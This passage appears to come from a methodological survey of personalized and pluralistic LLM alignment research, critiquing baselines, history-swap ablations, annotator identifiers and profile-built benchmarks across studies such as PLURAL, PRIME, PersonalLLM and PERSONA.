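Results also varied more than the averages show. In 7 of the 24 combinations of model and attribute, the profile did worse than the name. With GLM-4, for example, accuracy for regions fell from 62.5% to 58.7%. The biggest gains came where the name had worked unusually badly. Phi-4 scored only 42.8% when the prompt named a race and 44.5% when it named a religion, compared with 58.1% and 57.1% for Qwen3, and the profiles raised Phi-4's scores to 52.5% and 57.4%. Naming a race or religion may make Phi-4 overcautious or push it towards a caricature. If so, part of the gain comes from removing a harmful cue. A prompt with no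 group information would test this, but the comparison does not include one.

### Baselines that know different amounts about a country

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) chose the baselines in *PLURAL* by the kind and amount of cultural information each receives. PLURAL is a set of training data that they built from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. For 100 people per country, language models turned each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a reply the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using roughly 18,000 reply pairs per country. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

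The test comes from a different survey, GLOBE, which scored countries on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness, by questioning middle managers. The model responds to 100 dilemmas per dimension, and a GPT-5 Mini judge scores each response from 1 to 7. The error is the mean absolute difference, over the nine dimensions, between the model's average score and the country's published score.

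| System | Information about the country | Error relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Country prompt | Its name | 1.4% to 6.3% lower, not significant |
| Score prompt | Its name and its published scores on the nine test dimensions | Inconsistent, often no lower |
| Training on Community Alignment | Real choices between chatbot answers by people there (India and Brazil only) | Moderately lower in India, no gain in Brazil |
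| Training on PersonaHub | Invented personas (India only) | 7.0% lower |
| Training on PLURAL | Survey answers of 100 people | 15.7% to 27.7% lower |

The abstract reports a reduction in error of up to 27.7% "relative to strong baselines". This figure compares PLURAL in India with the unmodified model, which has no information about the country. The error there fell from 1.304 to 0.943. The country prompt is a fairer baseline, and it lowered the error by at most 6.3% in any country, so PLURAL's reduction in India relative to that prompt is still at least about 23%.

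The score prompt helped very little, even though it contains the numbers that determine the result. A likely reason is that the numbers do not settle any particular dilemma. In one dilemma, the user has to decide whether to compete with coworkers for a promotion. A country's assertiveness score of, say, 4.2 out of 7 gives no clear answer. To average 4.2, the model would have to choose the assertive option in the right share of dilemmas. So this baseline had more relevant information than PLURAL in one sense, but in a form that an 8-billion-parameter model could hardly use.

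The PersonaHub comparison comes closest to isolating the value of the survey answers. PersonaHub is a large public collection of synthetic personas. Agarwal and colleagues ran India-related personas through the same pipeline that had produced PLURAL, then trained one model on 5,000 of the resulting pairs and another on 5,000 pairs from PLURAL. The errors in India can be split up as follows:

- 1.304 for the unmodified model
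- 1.213 after training on PersonaHub, a fall of 0.091
- 1.069 after training on the same amount of PLURAL, a further fall of 0.144
- 0.943 after training on all the Indian data in PLURAL, a further fall of 0.126

The method is the same in the middle two steps, so the fall of 0.144 is a reasonable estimate of how much real survey answers help compared with invented personas. The estimate may be a little too high because the researchers selected personas that contained the string "india", which could include people from Indiana unless they also checked for whole words.

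These steps do not show whether fine-tuning was the best way to use the survey. None of the baselines had the Indian respondents' answers in its prompt, so the effect of fine-tuning itself, separate from the effect of the information in PLURAL, is unknown.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is specific to each country. The average distance between two of the five countries' GLOBE profiles is 0.494, but the average distance between the models trained for them is only 0.089. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this compression to the training method, because supervised fine-tuning on the same data preserved up to 30% of the original spread and DPO only 18%. But the Indian model's error fell by 0.361, so its profile must have moved at least that far from the unmodified model's, about four times the average distance between the trained models. Most of that shift was therefore probably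 common to all five countries, and a single model trained on the pooled data without country labels might have achieved much of the gain.

Agarwal and colleagues partly anticipated this concern. They tested two Qwen models on Brazil, which is further from the global average than India, so that a model could not improve simply by moving towards the average. PLURAL still did better than every baseline, but the error fell by only 6.7% and 6.0%.

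In a blind test, people from India, Brazil and Japan judged which of two responses was more typical of values in their country. The estimated probability that they favored the PLURAL model over the unmodified one was 66%. Against the model trained on Community Alignment it was 57%, which was not significantly above chance. The researchers used the 36 dilemmas with the largest gaps between the models' automatic scores, so the preference would probably be weaker on typical dilemmas. They did not have people compare the PLURAL model with the country prompt, which is the easiest alternative and the one an operator would try first.

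### Ablations that change information and ablations that change method

In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict how a country's population would answer a survey question, without using any survey answers. Their method always groups people by age and gender, and a language model decides whether education, religion or ethnicity is also relevant. It then lists the possible combinations, such as young religious women, and removes implausible ones. For each remaining group, Mistral 7B writes a persona and one to three short viewpoints. A second model predicts an answer distribution for each viewpoint, and the method averages these distributions first within groups and then across them.

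The main simple baseline, direct prompting, names the country and asks the question once. The table gives results on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of about 2,100 survey questions in 131 countries. The score is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the predicted and real distributions. It is 0 when they match exactly and grows as they diverge.

| System | What differs from the full method | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
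|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, equal group weights | – | 0.2869 | 0.2669 | 0.2681 | 0.2757 |
| No groups | Mainly method | 0.3015 | 0.3114 | 0.3058 | 0.3147 |
| One viewpoint per group | Method only | 0.3057 | 0.3396 | 0.3854 | 0.3963 |
| All five attributes for every question | Method, with slightly more information | 0.2894 | 0.2784 | 0.2802 | 0.2885 |
| Groups weighted by population | Uses more information | 0.2884 | 0.2749 | 0.2750 | 0.2835 |
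| Direct prompting | Both | 0.3224 | 0.4178 | 0.3906 | 0.4076 |

The version without groups generates several viewpoints from the country name and the question. Removing the groups also removes some public statistics, such as which religions and ethnic groups the country has. But little information is lost, because the groups are weighted equally and their sizes have almost no effect on the prediction.

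The version without groups has the same side information as direct prompting, but it still achieves 59% of the full method's improvement over direct prompting with Mistral and about 70% with the other three models. Most of the gain therefore comes from generating several viewpoints and averaging the predictions, which requires knowing only the country's name.

Direct prompting at a temperature of 1, without any personas, might produce part of this gain. Wu and colleagues computed the answer distributions at a temperature of 0.1, which exaggerates differences between probabilities. If a model's own probabilities for two answers are 60% and 40%, this temperature turns them into about 98% and 2%. One such prediction matches a divided population poorly, but an average of many can come close. A temperature of 1 would avoid this problem. Wu and colleagues found that their method helps mainly on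 questions where opinion is divided, and that its predictions stay about as concentrated as the baselines' where most people agree. The method therefore does not flatten all predictions indiscriminately, but a higher temperature could easily have a similar effect.

Limiting each group to one viewpoint removes no information about the country, yet the two Qwen models then perform almost as badly as with direct prompting. The prediction still averages over groups, but most groups presumably get much the same answer.

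Population weights are the clearest case of extra information that does not help, since they made the predictions slightly worse for all four models. Wu and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger for groups with larger weights, which might explain this. The weights are also rough estimates, because the method multiplies separate statistics for age, religion and so on as if they were independent.

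Attribute selection mattered more on VITAL, a subset of questions about health and the environment. Using all five attributes every time raised the distance from 0.2547 to 0.3530 with Qwen2.5, and was the most harmful change for every model. In a separate analysis that varied only the information, however, adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender lowered the distance on VITAL by 0.199, and education added almost nothing more. This analysis covers only questions and countries where all the sets of attributes were available, and Wu and colleagues warn against comparing its numbers with those from the main ablation.

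Two of the baselines had far more information than the method under test, Demographic Pluralism. A fine-tuning method by Cao and colleagues was trained on the real answer distributions for 730 other questions. On the remaining questions, it scored 0.217 with Mistral, much better than Demographic Pluralism's 0.292 (lower is better). It did worse than Demographic Pluralism with the other three models, and with Qwen2.5 it scored 0.539, worse even than direct prompting at 0.394. Prompts to Proxies, which uses real answers to weight a fixed set of simulated respondents, did worse than Demographic Pluralism with all four models.

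The Mistral result suggests that real answers contain a lot of usable information about new questions. The Qwen2.5 result looks more like failed training than evidence that such answers are useless. A plain prompt with the country's real answers to the most similar training questions would be a useful addition here too, because it requires no training.

### What demographics reveal about one person

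Most personalized alignment aims at individuals, and a group label is usually weak information about an individual. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) estimated how weak it is before testing any language model. They took ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts, for example for toxicity or politeness, and fitted a linear regression to predict each rating from the rater's demographics (and sometimes attitudes and habits), with a separate intercept for each text.

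The personal variables explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variance. Differences between the texts explained much more in most datasets, and about 25% to 70% of the variance remained unexplained. For comparison, a similar regression that used attitudes and behavior as well as demographics explained 71.9% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, though voting is unusually predictable from these variables.

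A regression is a useful informed baseline. Hu and Collier asked language models to predict 600 people's answers to 21 election survey questions from descriptions of those people. One of the best models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, captured 81% of the variance that a regression with the same variables explained. No model did better than the regression, and when the variables explained less than 10% of the variance, the models often captured almost none of it. The comparison somewhat favors the regression, because the researchers fitted it to real answers and the models saw none. A company without such answers could not fit the regression.

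They also compared prompts with and without a description of the rater on four of the rating datasets. The average gains were small, and one of the largest individual gains is hard to attribute to information about the rater. On a toxicity dataset, the description raised the share of variance that Llama 2 70B explained from 17% to 40%, but the personal variables explained only about 3% in the regression. None of the other five models gained more than 3 points. Llama 2 70B is a base model without chat training, so the longer prompt may have helped by making the task clearer.

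Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, ran a larger test with 17 models and seven datasets. Only two of the datasets included the raters' own demographics. On these two, adding the demographics raised accuracy at predicting individual ratings by 1 to 4 points, for example from 34% to 37% for InstructGPT on a sentiment task. For the other five, they borrowed rater profiles from one of the first two datasets, predicted each text's rating with five of these profiles, and took the majority answer. Any improvement on those five datasets must come from the changed prompt or the majority vote, not from information about the people who rated the texts. A baseline with five differently worded prompts would also have had the advantage of voting.

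The models in these two papers are old, and current ones may use a description better. But they cannot extract more than the description contains, and Hu and Collier's regressions do not depend on any language model. A regression without interactions can miss some patterns, though, so its figures are not strict upper limits. Newer results are broadly similar. In 2025, Sorensen and colleagues found demographics nearly useless outside political opinion, even for a model trained to use them, and in PLURAL the country prompt changed little. An exception is Ryan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter judge, which did better with demographics than with a history.

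### Annotator identifiers

Some models of human ratings receive an identifier for each annotator, and sometimes the annotator's demographics as well. An identifier looks like an empty label, but a model that trains on many ratings by annotator 17 can learn that annotator 17 is strict about insults and lenient about swearing. If ID is the identifier and D the demographics, then D follows from ID, and the information in the identifier splits into two parts:

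I(Y; ID | X) = I(Y; D | X) + I(Y; ID | X, D)

The last term is everything stable about the person that the demographics miss. It is never negative, so for known annotators an identifier is at least as informative as the demographics. Suppose demographics account for 2% of the variance in ratings, and lasting differences between people in the same group account for another 20%. A model with both inputs could then explain 22 percentage points more of the variance than a model with neither. A paper that reported this gain as the benefit of modeling demographics would overstate that benefit by a factor of eleven. The proper baseline has the identifiers but no demographics, and in this example it would match the model with both inputs, given enough ratings per person.

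Demographic attributes can also unintentionally identify individuals when combined. The five attributes that Beck and colleagues use have 3, 6, 7, 8 and 3 possible values, which makes 3,024 combinations. In a dataset with a few hundred annotators, many would be the only person with their combination. A model trained on ratings labeled with such detailed profiles could then memorize individuals while appearing to learn about groups. Beck and colleagues did not face this risk because they did not train their models on the ratings.

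The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a fact about its members. Hu and Collier trace this concern about demographic modeling to a 2023 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues. Researchers can miss the mistake when a model has memorized individuals, because the model predicts well for the people it has seen and the researchers credit the group labels for that accuracy.

Testing on new annotators distinguishes learned group patterns from memorized individuals. A model has learned nothing about a new person's identifier, so only patterns that hold across a group can help. Sorensen and colleagues tested their predictors this way, so memorizing individuals could not have inflated their figures for demographics. For annotators who appear in both training and test data, researchers can replace each profile with an arbitrary code unique to that person. If accuracy stays the same, the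 gain does not depend on what the demographics mean.

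## Removing or swapping the user's information

Researchers can test a personalized method by changing only the information it receives, for example by removing the user's history or substituting another user's. This complements an informed baseline, which changes the method and keeps the information the same. If the score stays the same, the method was not benefiting from the history. If the score falls, the history mattered in some way, but the size of the drop depends heavily on what replaced it.

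Romanova and colleagues compared four such changes on one task, news categorization from LaMP, a public benchmark of personalized language tasks. The task is to assign an article to one of 15 categories. The test has 1,605 articles from 323 users, and each user's history contains six earlier articles. The system compresses the history into eight vectors and feeds them to Qwen2.5 3B, a language model whose weights stay fixed. They trained the system three times with users' own histories, then changed only the histories at test time. They also trained three copies of the system as a no-history baseline.

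| History | Question it answers | Accuracy (%) | Lead of the user's own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | – | 79.4 | – |
| None in training or testing | How much do histories add to this system? | 77.1 | 2.3 |
| A similar user's | Does it matter whose history it is when the topics are close? | 75.8 | 3.6 |
| Hidden at test time only | How much does the trained model rely on having a history? | 74.5 | 4.8 |
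| A random user's | How much worse is a mismatched history than the right one? | 69.2 | 10.1 |

The system scores 79.4% when built with user histories and 77.1% when built without them, so collecting histories gains 2.3 points. The 4.8-point figure is less relevant to deciding whether to collect them, because it compares the system with a model trained with histories but tested without them, which nobody would choose to deploy. Training without histories recovers 2.6 of those points, presumably because the model learns to use more of the information in the article.

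The 10.1-point gap overstates the benefit of the user's history even more. With a random user's history, the system scores 7.9 points below the model that never had one, so nearly four fifths of the gap is harm from misleading information rather than benefit from the correct history.

The 2.3-point gain was fairly steady across the three training runs (2.1, 2.1 and 2.6). But it is a difference between separately trained models, and when Romanova and colleagues retrained a related model with the same settings, its accuracy changed by one point. The true gain could easily be somewhat smaller or larger.

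### The user or the user's topics

To see how much of the random-swap penalty comes from topics, Romanova and colleagues removed the text of the six earlier articles and left only their category names. The model scored 76.7% with the user's own categories and 68.0% with a random user's. This 8.7-point gap is 86% of the original 10.1-point gap, even though the model was not trained on bare category names. The random swap therefore seems to lower the score mainly by giving the model misleading information about the user's categories.

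Even with the user's own category names, the model scored 0.4 points below the baseline trained without user history. So an input can produce a large swap penalty while providing no net benefit.

The benefit of the full history also depended on whether the correct category appeared among the six earlier articles. Compared with hiding the history, showing the user's own history raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the category appeared and lowered it by 0.7 points when it did not.

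Romanova and colleagues then built synthetic histories from other people's articles. Each article matched the category of the one it replaced, and the six together were close to the user's own history on a standard measure of text similarity. They came from almost six different people on average, so they could hardly reflect any one person's taste. The model scored 78.4% with these histories, 0.9 points below its score with the user's own. The 95% interval for this difference is 0.1 to 1.8 points when it accounts for variation between users, but an interval based only on the three training runs includes zero. The score with synthetic histories was still 1.3 points above the trained no-history baseline, so more than half of the 2.3-point gain remained when none of the articles belonged to the user.

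The system still needs user data, because building a synthetic history requires knowing which topics to match. A person's usual topics are information about that person, so a system that uses them is personalizing. But the result casts doubt on the stronger claim that the system has learned something about the user's individual judgment. Much of the personalized alignment literature makes claims of that kind, about how someone likes to be answered and not just what they ask about.

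Replacing one or two of the six articles with articles from a random user lowered performance by at most 0.2 points. The loss grew to 4.5 points with four replaced and 10.1 with all six.

### Users the model has not seen before

All 323 test users also appeared in the training data, with earlier articles, so a model could use a history as an identifier, as models of human ratings can do with detailed demographics. In one experiment, Romanova and colleagues replaced each user's history with a similar user's and kept the same replacement in training and testing. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as with the right histories. When they then gave this model the users' own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The model may have learned to recognize the replacement histories, or it may have learned what their original owners' topics implied about the users who received them, and the experiment cannot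 distinguish between the two.

To test on new users, they split the 323 people into two halves, trained three models on each half, and tested every model on both halves. The table shows how many points the user's own history leads by, with 95% intervals.

| Replacement history | Users seen in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden at test time | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| A random user's | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
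| A similar user's | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Synthetic, same categories | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For new users, randomly swapping histories still lowers performance by 7.9 points, but the model does only slightly better with a user's own history than with the history hidden, and the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The random swap alone is therefore strong evidence that the model depends on users' histories, but it doesn't show whether new users benefit from providing them.

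This part of the study did not include a baseline trained without histories. If training without histories again gave accuracy 2.6 points higher than hiding them, new users' own histories would have lowered accuracy by almost 2 points. The intervals also do not rule out a small benefit. Each model was trained on only half of the users, and with more users it might have learned patterns that generalize better to new ones.

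The task also has limits. LaMP has since replaced news categorization with film tagging, and six articles is far less history than many services store. A pilot on film tagging, with one training run and only new users, scored 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. Scores were about 5 points higher with any of these histories than with the history hidden, so the model had probably learned to rely on having some history but gained little from its content. On four other LaMP tasks, the user's own history and a random user's gave almost the same scores.

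In the news test, a tenth of the users accounted for about half of the total effect of the random swap. This could reflect a large benefit for a small minority, but most of the concentration could be chance, because each user had only about five test articles. When Romanova and colleagues simulated users who all had the same underlying effect, the results were almost as unequal.

### Which parts of a history matter

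An older experiment seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, found that personal information matters more than similarity of content. They trained Flan-T5, a small Google language model, on six LaMP tasks with one past item in the prompt. They took the item from the user or from other people, and chose it at random or by its similarity to the current question. A similar item from someone else helped with film tags and paper titles but worsened results on the other four tasks. A similar item from the user's own history did best on almost every task.

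The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues matched a single item to the current question, whereas Romanova and colleagues matched a whole history to the user's own. A model can learn that this user's articles are mostly about politics from six strangers' articles in the user's usual categories, but not from one stranger's article about a football match. Both results are consistent with the user's habits being the useful part of a history, and a synthetic history can preserve many of them.

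Wu and colleagues also tested which part of each past item mattered by combining inputs, such as abstracts, from one set of items with outputs, such as titles, from another. The user's own outputs accounted for most of the effect. Pairing them with the right inputs rarely mattered, except for product ratings, where a list of scores means little without the matching reviews. Leaving out the inputs also made room for more outputs within the model's 512-token limit. On film tagging, this raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 57.1% to 62.6%.

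A plain list of the user's past tags would therefore be a good informed baseline for film tagging, and a count of them might do nearly as well. Preference pairs are probably more like the ratings, because two answers reveal little about a person's taste unless the system knows which one the person chose. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the findings are partly of historical interest.

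The in-context experiment by Rezk and colleagues had no control that used other authors' titles. Such a control would probably have shown some gain too, because Wu and colleagues found that other researchers' titles for similar papers improved title writing.

*Less Is Personal* includes a closer version of that control. Its method, ENOUGH, chooses which past records to include in a prompt. In training, it compares each record with records from other users that are similar in content, relevance to the question, length and, where available, date. In the final test, the researchers replaced the chosen records and measured how much the prompt raised the correct answer's average log-probability per token, compared with an empty profile.

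| Records in the prompt | Gain in log-probability per token | Quality index |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 | 100.0 |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 | 99.1 |
| Random records from other users | 0.012 | 98.5 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 98.0 |

Matched records from other people preserve 59% of the gain. The empty profile is a fair reference here because the language model was never trained to rely on histories, so removing them does not damage it as it did the news model.

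The 59% could be too high or too low. Matching covered 87.5% of the records, and the unmatched ones may have been the most distinctive, which would make the figure too high. It may be too low because ENOUGH learned to prefer records that helped more than other people's did. With records from an ordinary search, other people's might preserve a larger share. *Less Is Personal* also cautions that the comparison measures how a replacement affects one language model, not the causal effect of a user's preferences.

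### When a similar person's history does more harm

Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025), in *PRIME*, found a pattern almost the reverse of the news result. Their data come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The system ranks the replies to a post by how likely they are to change the author's mind, and the author gives awards to the replies that did. PRIME trains an adapter on each author's past discussions and has the model reason from a summary of the author's views before it answers. The test uses 133 posts by 41 authors, chosen after removing posts that were too easy to handle without the author's history.

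Zhang and colleagues replaced an author's summary and adapter with those of another author, at four levels of similarity. Every ranking score fell, most steeply when the two authors were similar and less steeply when they were very different. In the news test, by contrast, random swaps did less harm when the two histories were more alike.

Their explanation is that people who write about the same subjects can be persuaded by very different things, so a similar author's profile leads the model to confidently apply the wrong preferences. A very different profile has little bearing on the post, so the model falls back on general knowledge. This would also explain why PRIME's result differs from the news result. A similar user's history is a good substitute when the task is to identify a topic, but two people who often post about gun laws may find opposite replies convincing.

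The difference may have other causes. PRIME's swap changes the adapter, and therefore some of the model's weights, whereas Romanova and colleagues changed only the input to a fixed model. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity from the text of users' posts, although adding the replies that had persuaded those users did not change the trends much. The test also has only 133 posts, so the standard error on how often a persuasive reply ranks in the top three is about 4 percentage points, and the shape of the curve may partly be noise.

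Even with a dissimilar author's profile, PRIME did better than the non-personalized baseline. Zhang and colleagues credit the reasoning step. Another likely cause is that each adapter learned to rank persuasive replies from its author's discussions, while the baseline had no such training. If so, some of PRIME's lead comes from training that another person's data could also provide. With Llama 3.1 8B, that lead was 7.5 points, with PRIME averaging 34.1 across four ranking measures and the baseline 26.6. A single adapter trained on all authors' discussions, without their identities, would be a better baseline for measuring what PRIME gains from knowing the author.

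### When a swap changes almost nothing

Swapping the user's information gives the most decisive result when the score barely changes. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) have a language model write 64 candidate texts for a user and train a small ranking model to pick the best one. In part of their evaluation, the task is to explain why a product or business suits the user. The score is ROUGE-L, from 0 to 1, against text the user wrote.

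The six baselines, VPL, PAL, PReF, LoRe, GPO and SynthesizeMe, received labelled pairs from up to eight of the user's earlier interactions, while the new ranker received only a written profile. Unusually, the baselines had more side information than the new method. On the Amazon data, GPO scored 0.2690, the ranker 0.2641, VPL 0.2628 and LoRe 0.2503. The ranker also finished close to VPL and behind GPO on the Yelp and Google data.

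Ma and colleagues then gave each user another user's fitted parameters or context set. The swap changed the score of every trained method, including their own, by at most 0.0008. GPO's lead over the ranker is at least six times that on all three datasets, and the ranker's lead over LoRe is larger still. Most of these differences must therefore come from how well each method picks good candidates for people in general. SynthesizeMe was not among the trained methods, but its persona did not help much either. A judge without the persona scored higher on Amazon and almost the same on the other two datasets.

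The swap shows that almost any other user's interactions would have worked as well for GPO as the user's own eight. Comparing GPO only with an uninformed reward model on these data would not have revealed this. GPO would probably have won, and a researcher could easily have credited its knowledge of the user. A method built to personalize can therefore receive real user data and beat its baseline without that data contributing measurably to its lead.

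*Rethinking Personalized Generation* explains this result by saying that the language model had the user's profile in its prompt when it wrote the candidates, so all of them already suited the user. This is plausible, but testing it would require candidates written without the profile. The labelled pairs may also have contained little information about the user's taste. Ma and colleagues labelled a candidate as chosen if it overlapped more with the user's text, which may mostly reward typical review wording. They did not swap the profile in the writing prompt, so the profile's contribution is unknown.

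The same paper includes a trained informed baseline for the ranker itself, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that reads the same profile and trains on candidates from the same source. The reward model beat a 30-million-parameter version of the ranker on all nine datasets, by 0.004 to 0.026. The case for the ranker is therefore that it needs much less compute, which is a good reason to use it.

### Why a swap cannot replace an informed baseline

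If replacing the user's data doesn't change a method's performance, researchers can rule out that data as the source of any gain. A large drop is much harder to interpret, because even the simplest methods would show one.

In the earlier example, two groups disagree on 40% of prompts, and a fifth of users are in the smaller group. Knowing the group label raises the best possible accuracy from 92% to 100%. If the lookup table gets a random user's label instead, the label is wrong for 32% of users and accuracy falls to 87.2%. This swap penalty is 12.8 points, although adding the correct label improves accuracy by only 8 points. If the label always comes from the other group, the penalty is 40 points. The table would pass any test of whether it depends on user information, but its method effect is zero because it is the simple baseline.

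In the news experiment, Romanova and colleagues also gave the histories as plain text to Qwen2.5 3B, without any training on the task. It scored 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with none and 58.3% with a random user's. The trained system ranked the four conditions in the same order. Replacing the user's own history with a random user's lowered the score by 7.9 points for the prompted model and 10.1 for the trained system, so the prompted model's score depends on the right history almost as much.

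Performance can also drop because of formatting. When the same model predicted product ratings from text histories, its average error rose from 0.75 stars without a history to 1.03 with the user's own history and 1.57 with a random user's. Most of the increase came from invalid ratings, and the error hardly changed among valid ones.

The trained system has an accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 66.2% for the plain prompt, but this difference is not a fair measure of the method's effect, because only the trained system trained on the task. A fair informed baseline would train on the same articles and receive the history in a simple form. Always predicting the user's most frequent category in the training data, without reading the article, is right 67.5% of the time. A classifier that reads the article and also gets that category would be easy to build, but Romanova and colleagues did not train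 one, so it is unknown whether eight vectors computed from a user's history are more useful than the name of one category.

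## Benchmarks and judges built from the user's profile

In many benchmarks, researchers use the user's profile, or the failures of models without it, to decide which answers count as correct, which items to keep and who judges the results. A baseline without the profile may then score badly partly because of how the researchers built the test.

### Correct answers computed from the profile

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, had eight strong language models answer each one, and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. A simulated user i is a list of ten weights w, and the user's score for answer y to prompt x is

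Rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ¹RM¹(x, y) + wᵢ²RM²(x, y) + … + wᵢ¹⁰RM¹⁰(x, y)

The user prefers whichever answer scores highest, so anyone who knew the weights could compute the preferred answer in every case. PReF and LoRe assume a weighted sum of the same form, which should favor them, but they still did not beat the global reward model in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

Each user's weights on the ten reward models come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that add up to 1. When its parameter α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on a single reward model, and users with different reward models often disagree. When α is large, every user weights the ten models almost equally, so users mostly want the same answers. The choice of α therefore limits how much any method can gain from user data.

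With the small values that Zollo and colleagues tried, most of the 1,000 simulated users preferred the same answer on only about half of the prompts. A system that always picked the most popular answer would still be right at least 31% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight answers. The simulated users also tend to like answers with educational value and dislike very formal ones, and a system can learn these shared tastes without user data.

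An uninformed system is held to chance only if the test users split evenly on every pair. Otherwise it can beat chance by choosing the more popular answer. The UltraFeedback test of VPL met this condition exactly. Benchmarks based on PersonalLLM vary. In a version with eight users, each a single reward model, Dong and colleagues' general model did far better than chance without user data. Wang and colleagues' models without user data stayed at chance when each user was a mixture of ten reward models.

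*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* uses a synthetic setup in which any candidate answer can be the preferred one, depending on the preferences behind the user's past feedback. If such a test makes each candidate correct equally often, a system that ignores the history scores 50% with two candidates and 25% with four, and anything above that must come from the history. These baseline scores would follow from the test's design, so they would not be findings about the models. In an unbalanced test, a system could score 90% by always choosing a candidate that was correct for 90% of the histories. The paper found that off-the-shelf language models struggled to use the feedback in its setup, and that fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better.

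An uninformed system can also score far below chance. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 synthetic personas from US census data, adding personality traits, values and quirks. For each pairing of a persona and a prompt, GPT-4 first answered without seeing the persona, then rewrote its answer to reflect the persona's values. The benchmark always treats the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers, and a GPT-4 evaluator playing the persona agreed 96% of the time. In the main evaluation, a model writes an answer, and a critic that sees the persona decides whether the answer still needs revision to be properly but subtly personalized. Models that had not seen the persona passed only about 5% of the time, almost regardless of their size. This low rate mostly reflects the rule that a generic answer fails, and real people might have been happy with many of the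 answers that failed.

The same data could have the opposite bias if someone used the pairs to test reward models. Every preferred answer is a rewrite and every rejected answer is an original, so a model might score well without the persona by learning to recognize rewrites. A simple classifier similarly recognized the rejected titles that Rezk and colleagues first tried. Comparing two rewrites of the same answer, each for a different persona, would avoid this problem. Even when the answers are built from a profile, a judge may not need the profile to pick the right one, since a judge without it did well on the benchmark by Ma and colleagues.

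Castricato and colleagues checked their simulated preferences with 80 people, four for each of 20 personas. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the participants were also imitating the personas, so the check shows that people and GPT-4 draw similar conclusions from a written description, not that someone who fits the description would prefer the rewritten answer.

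Building tests this way is useful because the correct answers are known, the simulated users don't get tired, and every new method can be tested on the same users. Zollo and colleagues call human annotation the ideal but consider it impractical to use throughout development, and they don't claim that their simulated users closely resemble people. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, an image dataset on which models must tell apart 120 breeds of dog. Few people need a model to do this, but progress on ImageNet carried over to useful applications. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that a method trained on synthetic preferences can personalize to real users, but this claim is about training data, and testing it requires real users.

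A benchmark with a known answer key cleanly tests whether a system can follow preferences that the researchers specified. It can also measure a method effect, because the profile helps an informed baseline as much as it helps the method. The information effect, however, depends on how strongly the researchers made the simulated users disagree, so it is weak evidence of how much real users would gain from sharing their data.

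### Items that uninformed models get wrong

Researchers often remove test items on which everyone would want the same answer. Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 to drop questions unlikely to divide opinion. This step and some simpler filters left 3,868 of 8,011 prompts from PRISM. The GPT-4 filter depends only on the question. Other filters depend on how well models do without user data, so they can directly affect the baseline's score.

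Suppose, for example, that a benchmark has 1,000 items. On 600 of them, general taste settles the answer, and systems are right 90% of the time with or without user data. On the other 400, personal taste matters, and a system is right 50% of the time without user data and 70% with it. The researchers then keep only the items that their baseline without user data got wrong, which are 60 general items and 200 personal ones. The table gives the expected accuracy in percent if the systems make their mistakes independently within each group.

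| System | All 1,000 items | The 260 items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed baseline used for the filter | 74.0 | 0.0 |
| Another uninformed system, equally good | 74.0 | 59.2 |
| Informed system | 82.0 | 74.6 |

The informed system's lead over the baseline grows from 8 points to 74.6. Some of this growth is legitimate, because personal items now make up 77% of the test instead of 40%. This also increases the informed system's lead over the other uninformed system from 8 points to 15.4. The remaining 59.2 points of the lead over the baseline arise because the filter kept all of the baseline's mistakes, including the unlucky ones, and discarded every item that the baseline got right and the informed system got wrong. The other uninformed system also beats the baseline by 59.2 points, without any information about the user.

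Real distortions are smaller than this, because different models tend to make the same mistakes and a filter based on several models or runs keeps fewer unlucky items. Researchers could avoid most of the problem by filtering with one model and using another as the baseline.

In PRIME, Zhang and colleagues filtered their Reddit queries by difficulty, keeping 133 of 327, to prevent models from succeeding with "popularity heuristics" such as picking the kind of reply that persuades most people. That aim is sensible for a study of personal persuasion, but if the filter relied on models similar to the non-personalized baseline, it probably inflated PRIME's lead over that baseline. The swap experiment should be less affected, because it compares PRIME using the query author's own profile with PRIME using someone else's, and the filter favors neither.

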